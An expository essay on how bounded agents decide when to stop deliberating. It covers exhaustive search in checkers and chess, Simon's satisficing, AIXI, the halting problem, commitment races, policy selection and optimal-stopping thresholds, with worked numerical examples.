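# Exhaustive computation, stopping rules or autonomy: how a bounded agent decides when to stop thinking

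## The choice a designer faces

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. Choosing takes computation, and every real agent has limited time, memory and processing power. It eventually has to stop thinking and act, and its designer has to decide what determines when. The designer can let the computation run until it finishes, set a stopping condition in advance, or let the agent judge when to stop as it works. Decision theory, economics and computer science have each studied parts of this problem, often with little reference to one another.

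In *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, Boddy and Dean (1989) imagined designing the control program for a robot courier in Manhattan. The robot collects and delivers small parcels, and it earns more the sooner it finishes. It must plan the order of its stops and the path from each stop to the next. Planning a tour that avoids the Lincoln Tunnel at rush hour is probably worth the effort. Refining the path to an address straight down Fifth Avenue may gain very little, and if the robot delays too long, planning "may hurt more than it helps". Traffic might also shift while the robot is working out its route, although the simulation that Boddy and Dean went on to build leaves traffic out.

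Under *exhaustive computation* the courier compares every possible order of stops and then sets off. The size of the problem determines how long this takes, so nobody decides when to stop comparing. With ten stops there are 3,628,800 orders, and a machine that checks a million a second finishes in under four seconds. With fifteen stops there are about 1.3 trillion, and the same machine needs fifteen days.

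Before the courier leaves the depot, the designer sets a *stopping rule* that determines when planning ends. The rule might be "plan for two seconds, then go", or "go once the last thousand attempted changes have shortened the tour by less than one per cent". Under the second rule, planning time varies from day to day depending on how the search goes, but the condition stays as the designer wrote it.

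Under *discretion*, the courier decides during operation whether to keep planning or leave, based on how quickly its plan is improving, how many parcels are already late and current traffic.

The line between a stopping rule and discretion is blurry, since someone also wrote the program that exercises the discretion. A workable test is whether the designer could state, before the task begins, the condition that will end the computation. The designer can easily do this for the two-second rule. For a courier that weighs a dozen circumstances against one another, and perhaps learns from earlier trips how to weigh them, the designer can describe how the program decides but not the condition that will make it stop. Many programs fall between these two cases, and a reasonable person could classify them either way.

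### What thinking costs

An agent's *deliberation* is the computation it does to choose an action. *Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's goals. Deliberation can raise utility by finding a better action, and it can lower utility by using up time. The courier is an unusually simple case because both effects are measured in time. Its utility depends only on how long the deliveries take, so a second of planning lowers utility as much as a second of driving.

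Boddy and Dean quantify this trade-off in a simulated grid where each point has a one-in-five chance of holding an obstacle. The robot has a map, but can reach any destination without planning a path by heading towards it and working round obstacles as it meets them. This takes about three times as long as an unobstructed run, whereas a fully planned path is on average only 1.07 times the direct distance. A robot that covers one unit a second therefore needs roughly 300 seconds to travel to a point 100 units away without a plan, and 107 seconds with one. The planned path is the same however fast the robot plans, so whether it should plan depends on how long planning takes. At half a second for each step of the path, planning takes about 54 seconds, and the robot arrives more than two minutes sooner than it would without a plan. At three seconds a step, planning takes over five minutes, and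 the robot would have arrived earlier by setting off at once.

The robot can also plan a later leg of the tour while it drives an earlier one, without causing any delay. When planning is so slow that it is expected to help very little, Boddy and Dean find that only the last leg is worth planning, and only while the robot is already travelling between the other stops. How much an agent loses by spending time on thinking therefore depends on what else it could do in that time.

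For most agents the gain from thinking and the loss from waiting come in different units, and the designer has to put them on a common scale. A textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Computational Limits*, gives the general form. Let Q(t) be the value of the best action the agent has found after computing for time t, supposing it could have acted on it at the very start. Let C(t) be what the agent loses by waiting until t. The net value of stopping at t is then

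V(t) = Q(t) − C(t).

In the textbook's example, the program keeps its best answer so far and the penalty grows in proportion to the delay. V is highest at about 2.5 time units, and an agent that computes for longer than 4.3 units ends up worse off than if it had acted on its initial guess, which took almost no computation. The example's curve is smooth, but in practice quality tends to rise in jumps, as one best solution replaces another. The penalty is also seldom proportional to the delay, since it usually depends on deadlines that the agent may not know. And the agent typically doesn't know how much a little more reasoning would improve its answer.

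That ignorance is why a second kind of reasoning comes in. An agent choosing a route can ask whether Tenth Avenue is quicker than Eighth, which is a question about the task. It can also ask whether another second of search would be likely to turn up a quicker route, which is a question about its own reasoning. Computer scientists call the work of answering this second question *metareasoning*. As the textbook points out, time spent on metareasoning may come out of the time for reasoning about the task.

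The three options differ in who does the metareasoning and when. Exhaustive computation involves none. With a stopping rule, the designer does it once, in advance and without time pressure, and the agent only has to check whether the condition holds. An agent with discretion does it while working on the problem, with better information about the case at hand but less time than the designer had.

### Bounded rationality

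Why not simply define the right choice as the best one, and treat every shortfall as an engineering defect? The classical theory of choice does roughly this. For each available action a, it takes every outcome s that might follow, multiplies the value V(s) by the probability P(s | a) that the outcome will follow from that action, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · V(s).

The rational agent picks the action with the largest total, its *expected utility*. The formula has no term for the work of evaluating it.

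Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist who later worked on artificial intelligence, objected to this picture in the 1950s. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* sets out what it requires of an agent, which must be able to specify every possible outcome, attach a definite pay-off to each, rank all the pay-offs consistently, and know the probabilities. Simon found no evidence that people perform these computations in even moderately complex situations. He proposed replacing this "global rationality" with rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity an organism has.

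Simon treated limits on computation as constraints on choice, like the top speed at which an animal can run. That speed limits the animal's options, but nobody calls the animal irrational for failing to run faster. On his account, part of what a theory of choice treats as the "environment" may lie inside the organism itself.

Simon illustrated this with chess. In the middle game, a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, has about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon took two middle-game positions and, instead of evaluating every variation, looked for moves that seemed to lead to clearly won positions and then examined the opponent's replies to those moves. He had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each position. He offered these figures only as rough estimates, and two positions analysed by the theory's own author are weak evidence that the method leads to good chess. But they show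 how much computation a player can avoid by looking for a winning move instead of the best one. Simon called the general strategy of searching until something is good enough *satisficing*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* dates the phrase *bounded rationality* to slightly later, in 1957. In its broadest sense it means choosing well given limits on time, memory and information. Economists have often understood it as ordinary utility maximization, with the resources used in deciding added as constraints. Simon was more interested in how the agent searches, what makes it stop and how it combines what it has found. A designer can hardly avoid taking Simon's approach. An economist may be content to say that a firm behaves *as if* it had solved the constrained problem, but the person programming the courier has to supply the steps by which it reaches a decision.

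I. J. Good, a British statistician, made a similar complaint from within probability theory. In 1952 he called maximizing expected utility the ordinary principle of rationality, and observed that following it takes time and effort that real agents have an interest in saving. He later distinguished *type I rationality*, which maximizes expected utility as though thinking took no time or effort, from *type II rationality*, which takes that time and effort into account. A courier that takes the second-shortest route because it found that route in a tenth of a second falls short of the type I standard but may fully meet the type II standard.

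An agent has no reason to stop thinking early if thinking is free. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a similar piece of lore about evidence, sometimes called Good's Principle, which holds that a rational agent never turns down free information because at worst it leaves the agent where it was. According to this lore, apparent exceptions overlook the resources that learning uses. Once these are counted, the agent must trade off the quality of its choice against the resources needed to make it.

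The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with an example, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things the bettor already knows, so under the classical theory the bettor must compute it, even if the computation would cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that trying would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

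*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes two ways to make this allowance. The model can penalize the agent for the computation it uses, or let it compute without penalty up to a limit. The paper illustrates the penalty with a bet on whether a number is prime. In the formal version, a correct answer earns 10, saying "pass" earns 1, and any computation that runs past about a million steps loses 10. An algorithm that is always right but always slow therefore earns zero overall, so the agent does better to pass. By the type I standard, no algorithm could improve on the slow one. The agent will not usually know in advance how long an algorithm will take, so the model must also include the agent's beliefs about running times, which may be wrong.

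An agent that sensibly limits how much evidence it gathers can look prejudiced. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent has to guess a hidden bit from a series of noisy signals, each more likely right than wrong, and pays a small fee to read each one. After a certain number of signals, the next one is worth less than its fee, and the agent ignores everything that follows. Two such agents with slightly different starting beliefs can meet the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions, because one stopped before the later signals pointed the other way. Neither has made a mistake by the type II standard. Someone who sees only the conclusions, and not the fees, would have trouble telling this apart from bias. A designer who approves a stopping point has to accept that the agent will sometimes stop just before it reaches evidence that would have changed its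 mind.

### Two meanings of autonomy

A designer who lets an agent control its own computation gives it a kind of autonomy, but the word more often means freedom to act in the world. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls software agents autonomous because they decide when to act, while older programs mostly wait for a request. The agents' actions may use up real resources and be hard or impossible to undo. An agent can have either kind of autonomy without the other. A chess program that divides up its own clock controls its computation, but its only actions in the world are legal moves. A spacecraft too distant for human control may act for years on a mission plan whose contingency branches engineers on the ground wrote, while every calculation on board has a fixed time limit.

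Safeguards against one kind of autonomy therefore do little about the other. A cap on planning time will not keep the courier off the pavement, and could even put it there by cutting short the search for a safer route. A ban on using pavements does not limit how long the courier spends computing. Foster lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed agents and attributes it to a gap in how operating systems treat programs. An ordinary process has its resource limits imposed from outside, and nobody weighs its termination against the value of letting it continue.

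The two kinds of autonomy overlap when an agent has to act in order to think. If the courier drives round the block to see how the traffic is moving, its decision to keep deliberating is also a decision to drive. From here on, "autonomy" means discretion over computation unless otherwise noted.

### Mixed designs

Few practical systems use only one option. Boddy and Dean's robot courier uses all three. The designers run its planning methods many times beforehand and record how much travel time each tends to save for a given amount of computation. Once the robot has its list of deliveries, a scheduling program uses those statistics to divide the available time between improving the tour and planning the paths. If planning is quick compared with driving, the schedule gives each path all the time that could improve it, so the path search runs to completion.

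Simpler mixtures of autonomy and a stopping rule are easy to build. For example, the designer can let the courier plan for at most ten seconds but leave sooner if it judges that more planning isn't worth the wait. How well this works depends on how good the courier's judgement is and whether ten seconds is a sensible limit for the streets it is in.

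## Computing everything: what it requires and when it does harm

To compare every order of stops, the robot courier needs the full list of stops, the travel time between each pair, and a way to score a finished tour. In general, an exhaustive computation covers every action open to the agent and every outcome that might follow, and assigns each outcome a value. If an opponent moves next, it also covers every reply the opponent might make, every answer to those replies, and so on until no decisions remain. The result is the best action according to the model, so a courier whose model leaves out traffic could compare every tour and still choose one that runs into a traffic jam.

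The American mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, worked out what such a computation would involve for chess. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its rules force every game to end eventually, so in any position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. A machine could find out which by listing every possible continuation to the end of the game and then working backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Shannon imagined that two players of unlimited intellect would look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one would resign or they would agree a draw.

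Shannon assumed that a typical chess position has 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about 10³ possibilities. A game of 40 such pairs has about 10¹²⁰ variations. At one variation per microsecond, he wrote, the machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. His own figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years, but the correction makes no practical difference. Faster hardware would help little, because a machine a thousand times faster could look only one move further ahead for each side in the same time.

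Different sequences of chess moves often lead to the same position, so a machine that stored the right move for every position would have less to compute than one that searched every sequence. Shannon estimated that there are roughly 10⁴³ positions and judged this method equally impractical. He proposed a stopping rule instead, in which the machine cuts off the search at a set depth and estimates who stands better there.

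A complete answer does not always take a huge computation. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles. Shannon gives the known rule that if the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 become 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move would lose. With this rule, a player can evaluate every position without examining any continuations. Nobody knows a rule like this for chess, and Shannon thought there probably never would be one.

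### Where exhaustive computation has worked

Checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Jonathan Schaeffer, Neil Burch, Yngvi Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) announced a computer proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The work began in 1989, stopped in 1996, when the problem was still too hard, and resumed in 2001 on much faster machines. A set of tables that had taken seven years to compute the first time now took a month.

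The team worked from both ends of the game. They computed the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 3.9 × 10¹³ in all. They started with one piece on the board and added one at a time, so every capture led to a position they had already solved. They then searched forward from the opening until each line of play reached one of these solved positions, which took a search of roughly 10¹⁴ positions. Together, the two parts of the proof cover fewer than one in a million of the game's possible positions.

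The checkers proof can leave out the other positions because it only has to establish the result from the starting position. If the program proves that one of White's replies to an opening move by Black secures at least a draw, then Black's move cannot force a win, and the program can skip White's other replies. In the best case, a search that looks d moves ahead with b choices at each examines about b^(d/2) positions instead of b^d. With eight choices and ten moves, that is about 33,000 positions instead of a billion. Of roughly 300 three-move openings in checkers, the proof needed 19. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a *weak* solution, which gives the result and a way to achieve it from the starting position. A *strong* solution would give the result of every position, and they considered that unlikely any time soon.

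The savings depend on guessing well which move to examine first. The program that managed the proof sent out about 15.1 million positions for analysis, but the finished proof needed only 3.3 million of them. The team could only find out afterwards that almost four-fifths of the analysis was unnecessary. Even this exhaustive computation used stopping rules. One search program had a target of 15 seconds for each position, and if it proved nothing, another took over for 100 seconds.

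Schaeffer and colleagues expected Othello to be the next popular game solved. *Othello is Solved* (2023) reports a weak solution that required searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, some 15,000 times as many as the forward search for checkers.

Exhaustive computation has solved chess only for positions with up to seven pieces. Programmers covered all of these by building endgame tables backwards from checkmate. The free chess site Lichess, in *Op1* (2026), puts the number of legal seven-piece positions at about 4.2 × 10¹⁴. Adding one piece raises this to 3.8 × 10¹⁶, and a game starts with 32. Lichess describes full eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon". The programmer syzygy, in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, does not expect them before the end of 2030, despite having written software that could in principle compute them on ordinary hardware.

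Computing everything is difficult partly because it includes options that hardly ever matter. In chess, a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and players almost always choose the queen. According to Lichess, a program has to work through 175 eight-piece endings to evaluate king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn correctly. If it considered only promotions to queen, it would need only 8, but it would get some positions wrong.

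Lichess has put online a subset of the eight-piece positions, those in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already in the tables. The programmers could therefore solve this subset without the other eight-piece endings. It contains 1.3 per cent of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in real games. One is from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish that a single bishop move saved Black in that position, a move the table gives immediately.

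All these successes come from games with complete and unchanging rules, in which every line of play ends in an undisputed result. Each game also has some structure, such as compulsory captures in checkers, that lets a program discard whole branches or reuse earlier results. It mattered just as much that no player was waiting for a move while the computation ran. Checkers did not change between 1989 and 2007, and the answer applies to every future game. The courier, however, gets a new list of addresses every morning, and its parcels are late if comparing tours takes until the afternoon.

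### An agent that considers every environment

A checkers program is given the rules. An agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to discover the rules, so an exhaustive computation would have to cover every set of rules that might hold. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an idealized agent, AIXI, that does this.

AIXI acts in steps. At each step k it takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₖ. It assumes that some unknown computer program produces these percepts, and it considers every program that would have produced exactly the percepts received so far. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simple explanations count for more. AIXI then looks ahead to its final step m and chooses

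aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Each "max" selects the best action at one future step, and the "Σ" after it sums over the percepts that might follow. The last sum runs over all the programs that fit both the past and that imagined future. This resembles Shannon's calculation for chess, except that AIXI averages over what the environment might do, whereas Shannon's calculation is based on the opponent's worst reply.

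No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and AIXI would need to identify which ones run forever without producing the next percept. A machine could improve its estimate of the weights by running more programs for longer, but it could never determine how much the unfinished programs would eventually add. The definition also places the agent outside its environment, which does not change while AIXI computes, so nothing in the definition corresponds to C(t), the earlier formula's term for delay.

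Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only decision programs up to l bits long and allows each at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward. AIXItl uses only programs that it has proved never overestimate this reward, and it takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any agent that meets the same length, time and proof requirements.

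The guarantee requires about t × 2^l steps per decision, because AIXItl runs each of the roughly 2^l programs of up to l bits for up to t steps. If l is 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, and t is a thousand, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need around forty million years for one decision. Each additional bit would double that. AIXItl also relies on a stopping rule, since someone has to choose t before it starts.

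### No general test for whether a computation will finish

An agent waiting for a long computation may not know whether an answer will ever come. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this correctly in every case, a result known as the undecidability of the *halting problem*.

The proof begins with the assumption that there is a program H which reads any program and its input, and always reports correctly whether that program will finish. H can then be used to write a second program, D. When D reads a program, it uses H to check whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If H answers yes, D loops forever, and if H answers no, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops if H reports that it will finish, and finishes if H reports that it will loop. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

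A designer therefore cannot give an agent a monitor that switches off exactly those computations that would never finish. But the theorem only rules out a test that works for *all* programs. Programmers can prove that many particular programs finish, and anyone can find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Most randomly chosen programs finish early or not at all, so one that has already run for a long time will probably never finish. This is weak guidance in practice, because people don't choose the programs they run at random. The checkers project, for example, produced its proof eighteen years after it began.

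Knowing that a computation will finish is a poor reason to wait for it. Shannon's chess calculation would finish, but far too late to be useful. An agent deciding when to stop needs to know how good an answer it could have by the time it must act, and a proof that the computation halts may not include that information.

### Starting from the limit

Some researchers nevertheless prefer to study agents with unlimited computing power first. They argue that if nobody can say what an agent should compute without computing limits, adding a time limit will only make the question harder. For example, a researcher studying how a machine could infer a person's goals from their behaviour can assume that the machine learns perfectly from its data, and work out the data structures later. But the idealized steps must be ones that a real computer could approximate as closely as its resources allow.

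This approach works in chess. Nobody can complete Shannon's backward calculation, but it specifies what a shorter search should estimate and how to combine the estimates. Programmers have also built a rough, computable approximation of AIXI that learned to play simple games, including a version of Pac-Man.

Critics object that a limit puts almost no constraint on what happens before it. A program that does nothing for a century and then starts Shannon's calculation arrives at the same perfect move as one that starts immediately. AIXItl is provably optimal but useless in practice, because the proof ignores the factor of 2^l. The critics would rather fix the computing time, ask what an agent can best do with it, and only then let the time grow. Even as an ideal, AIXI is less secure than it looks, because its weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and Hutter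 later helped to show that every policy counts as optimal under one of the definitions he had used to recommend AIXI.

The objection seems right about when to stop. We can use a theory of agents that compute without using time or other resources to define the ideal the courier's plan should approach, but not to determine how long the courier should spend planning.

### When free thinking leaves an agent worse off

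So far the objection to exhaustive computation has been that it uses too many resources. It can also do harm when resources are no constraint, because other agents may respond to how the agent thinks. Their responses can create exceptions to Good's Principle, which says that a rational agent never turns down free information and so suggests that resource use is the only objection.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if they crash, each loses 10. Suppose each driver can work out, without effort, what the other will do, and the first driver decides to think everything through before choosing. If it finds that the second has committed to going straight, its best option is to swerve and lose 1 rather than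 crash and lose 10. The second driver can foresee this, so it has good reason to commit. If the first driver had instead committed to going straight before it knew anything about the second, the second would have seen this and swerved, and the first would have gained 1 instead of losing 1.

Good's Principle assumes that the facts stay the same whether or not the agent looks at them. Here the second driver commits *because* the first will look and give way. If the second driver had been going to commit anyway, looking would have saved the first driver from a crash.

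Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) generalized this in *The Commitment Races problem*, an online post about how artificial agents might bargain with one another. He considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their available actions, giving no weight to how those options came about. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms, which gives every agent a motive to commit as early as possible. The order depends on what each agent has already worked out about the others when it chooses, not on clock time, so an agent can fall behind by thinking about its rivals too soon.

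Real agents cannot foresee everything that follows from what they know, so each has to decide how long to study the situation before committing. They would do better as a group to wait and learn more, but each gains individually by committing early. In Kokotajlo's account, they therefore commit much sooner than would otherwise be sensible, and some of their commitments will clash.

He gives the example of two agents that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but disagree about what demand is fair. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. These often agree, but they differ if the agents have 100 units to divide and one of them has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution then gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky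 solution gives about 67 to the agent that can use all 100 and 33 to the other. If each has sworn to accept no less than its share under the rule that favours it, their demands add up to about 117. When they meet years later, they fight because each regards the other as the bully.

Kokotajlo introduced these as strong claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", and he was not certain that the problem is big. The argument is entirely theoretical, and most of the discussion since has been in online posts and comments.

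One reply is that a sensible agent can make early commitments unprofitable. For example, two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. One demands $6 and won't accept less, while the other thinks $5 is fair. The second can accept the demand with a probability just under 5/6, so that the first earns slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. The first would then have done better to ask for the fair share, however early the commitment came. This policy costs the second person money, because accepting every time would bring in $4 and accepting five times in six brings in about $3.33. An agent that cared only about the consequences of the choice in front of it would take the $4. The reply therefore doesn't refute Kokotajlo's claim about such agents, and the remaining disagreement is about whether real agents will be like that.

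The reply also relies on the other side adjusting to incentives. An agent that bound itself to demand $6, believing that most others would yield, won't lower its demand when it meets one that doesn't. The two then lose the whole $10 about one time in six. That is far better than permanent war, but both could have avoided the loss by thinking longer before they settled on their demands.

Kokotajlo's post addresses another objection, that people rarely make devastating threats, so there is little reason to expect them from machines. He answers that a machine could bind itself to a threat far more firmly than a person could, by rewriting its own code. A toddler he knew of, for example, once threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she had no way to make the threat binding. He adds that a machine might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation.

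One seemingly simple solution is for an agent to avoid thinking about the other agent until it has committed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally defended this approach, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author then claimed only that the proposed method could keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

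A more selective version would have an agent study bargaining in general for as long as it likes and put off only its thoughts about what particular rivals might do. The agent would then decide what to think about rather than how long to think. But it may be hard to separate thinking about bargaining from thinking about rivals, since an agent can hardly work out which bargaining strategies succeed without some idea of the strategies others will use.

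### Choosing a policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski had already proposed a way for an agent to keep thinking without being harmed by what it learns. The agent decides how it will use its later conclusions before it reaches them.

Demski's agent relies on a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a given program will output, and improves them the longer it runs. Pₙ denotes the inductor's beliefs after n stages. An ordinary agent would compute Pₙ and take the action with the highest expected utility. Demski's agent pauses at an earlier stage, f(n), and uses its cruder beliefs to choose a *policy*, a rule that will turn Pₙ into an action. It then runs the inductor to stage n and follows the policy, so it can still use everything it learns after choosing the policy.

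This helps in a puzzle where an agent does worse because it has more computing power than a predictor. The predictor places a closed box beside an open one containing a small sum. It puts a large sum in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take only that box. With its extra computing power, the agent can work out exactly what the predictor did. Once it knows, taking both boxes always brings in more. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning, and leaves the closed box empty. An agent that chose its policy early, while the predictor could still simulate it, would commit to taking only the closed box and would find the large sum inside.

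In a second puzzle, a reliable predictor bases its offer on a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd. Before the agent has computed the digit, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950. Once it learns that the digit is odd, paying just loses $100. The agent therefore has to choose its policy before it computes the digit. If f(n) grows more slowly, the agent chooses at a cruder stage and can cope with digits that are easier to compute, but it also takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. If it chooses too early, its beliefs are chaotic and the policy may be absurd.

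Demski called the method "just a dirty trick" that depends on a careful choice of f, and he offered no principle for making that choice. He also noted that the agent can't change its policy once it has chosen one. He would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without undermining itself, and he doubted that this approach would lead to one.

Demski believes that in one case no choice of f would help. An agent that learns by occasionally trying random actions comes to a bridge, which a troll will blow up if the agent crosses as one of these experiments. Crossing deliberately is safe. According to Demski's sketch of a proof, the agent will sooner or later find an argument that deliberate crossing is dangerous too, and will then cross only at random. Every random crossing ends in an explosion, which seems to confirm the argument. A slower f only delays the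 moment when the agent finds it. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano, another researcher, wrote in the comments that he did not believe it.

Other commenters tried to fill the gap left by f. Richard Ngo asked why the agent shouldn't use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that each extra layer gives more protection against learning too much but also gives more power to a selector that knows very little. He considers the problem unsolvable in general, because an agent can't know which facts to avoid learning before it chooses unless it has already thought about them at length or started with lucky assumptions. Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent watch for such puzzles from the beginning and decide as soon as it recognizes one. Demski answered that an agent at that stage doesn't know enough to recognize them.

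## Stopping rules written in advance

Someone has to choose Demski's stopping point, f(n), before the agent starts, and Demski had no principle for choosing it. Statisticians and economists have found such principles for simpler problems, in which an agent examines options one at a time and knows roughly what to expect from each. Their answers are precise, but how well they work depends on how accurately the designer has described the problem.

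The simplest rule is a *fixed budget*, such as two seconds of planning or twenty candidate routes. The designer knows in advance how much deliberation the agent will do, which helps if other parts of a machine are waiting for the answer. Many language models run under a cap on tokens, the fragments of text they produce. A *depth limit* restricts how far ahead the agent looks. A chess program might examine every sequence of six moves and then stop, however long that takes.

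Neither rule depends on what the agent has found. A courier whose rule is to examine twenty candidate routes will examine all twenty even if the first is almost perfect, and will stop after the twentieth even if all of them are terrible.

### Stopping at something good enough

With satisficing, the stopping point does depend on what the agent finds. Simon gave the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as the lowest acceptable price. The seller takes the first offer that reaches this threshold, which psychologists call an *aspiration level*.

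One objection is that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never get to compare the two, because sellers often have to answer each offer before seeing the next. Even when all the offers are available at once, the extra money may matter so little to the seller that treating both prices as "satisfactory" is a fair approximation.

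The agent doesn't have to rank the options or estimate how much better it might do by continuing. Simon compared this to planning a country's wartime production, where checking that a plan stays within the available labour and steel is a different task from finding the best such plan. If the planner only requires output above a certain amount, that is one more condition to check, and any plan that meets all the conditions will do.

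A satisficing agent's choice can depend on the order in which it examines the options. If three routes are good enough, the courier takes whichever it computes first. An outsider who knows only the courier's standard can't predict its choice, and anyone who controls the order can influence which route it takes.

There may also be no satisfactory option. Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when an agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it has trouble finding them, so if the search fails for long enough, some option becomes acceptable. He called this a "vague principle". An agent can also keep its standard and look for options it hadn't considered, and Simon called agents more persistent if they rely more on this.

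In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for the house on each day. It equals the price the seller can expect after turning down today's offers and choosing well from then on. The seller can calculate it by working backwards from the last day. For example, suppose three offers will arrive, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller has to take the last one, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the second offer is acceptable if it is at least 0.5. With those two offers still to come, the seller can expect 0.625, so the first offer has to be at least that much. The acceptance price falls as fewer offers remain, even though the seller has learned nothing discouraging about future offers.

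This calculation requires the seller to have almost complete information about the probabilities of all future offers. Simon thought real sellers would set a high price at first, watch what came in and adjust, "without ever making probability calculations". Some experimental evidence supports this general picture. In work by Caplin, Dean and Martin, cited in *Decisions over Sequences* (Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, 2026), people searched through options one by one and stopped when they found one that reached a certain value.

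### What one more look is worth

Optimal stopping theory is the mathematics of choosing when to act as information arrives piece by piece. In his online textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, the statistician Thomas Ferguson traces it to Abraham Wald's work on sequential tests, in which an investigator decides after each observation whether to collect another.

Suppose the courier has to judge whether a tunnel is open. It can buy noisy traffic reports one at a time, and it loses something if it judges wrongly. Ferguson's chapter *Applications. Markov Models* shows that the best decision about stopping depends only on the current probability that the tunnel is open, regardless of which reports led to it. The courier stops when this probability is close enough to 0 or 1 and otherwise buys another report.

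When an agent is searching among options, the stopping rule is a threshold on the best value found. Suppose each look reduces the agent's net return by c and reveals the value X of a new option. The values are independent draws from a distribution the agent knows, and the agent keeps the best option so far, whose value is z.

If the agent stops, it has z. If it takes one more look and then stops, it has the larger of X and z, minus c. A better option improves its position by X − z, while a worse one leaves it with what it already had. The look is therefore worth exactly its cost when

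c = E[max(X − z, 0)],

where E stands for the average over the possible values of X. The right-hand side shrinks as z rises, so only one value of z satisfies the equation. This is the *reservation value*. An agent whose best option is below it should look again, and an agent whose best option is above it should stop.

The equation covers only one more look, which is enough when the options are indistinguishable in advance. The best option so far never gets worse, so the expected gain from another look never rises. If the next look isn't worth taking for its own sake, no later one will be either, so it isn't worth taking as the start of a longer search.

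Ferguson's chapter shows that the same threshold is best even if the agent can't go back to earlier options, as long as new ones never run out. An agent following the rule never wants to go back, because it would already have taken anything good enough. In this unlimited search, the reservation value is also the average net result of following the rule.

### An example with 50 options

Suppose an agent can examine up to 50 options whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the courier, these might be candidate routes, each of which it has to compute before judging how good the route is. The agent keeps the best option it has seen, and its payoff is that option's value minus 0.02 for each option examined.

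If the agent examines all 50 options, the best is worth 50/51 on average, or about 0.98. The looks subtract 1.00 in total, so the average net result is about −0.02. The agent ends up with an almost perfect option, but it would have done much better to accept the first one it saw, for an average net result of 0.48 after one look.

The designer might instead fix the number of looks at n. The best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the net result is

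n/(n + 1) − 0.02n.

This is highest at six looks, which bring in 0.857 and cost 0.12, for a net result of about 0.74.

To find the reservation value, note that a new option beats z with probability 1 − z, and that when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The equation becomes (1 − z)²/2 = c, which gives

z = 1 − √(2c) = 1 − √0.04 = 0.8.

One option in five reaches 0.8, so the agent takes five looks on average, which subtracts 0.10 from the value of the option it accepts. That option is worth between 0.8 and 1, or 0.90 on average, so the average net value is 0.80. The agent runs out of options only about once in 70,000 searches.

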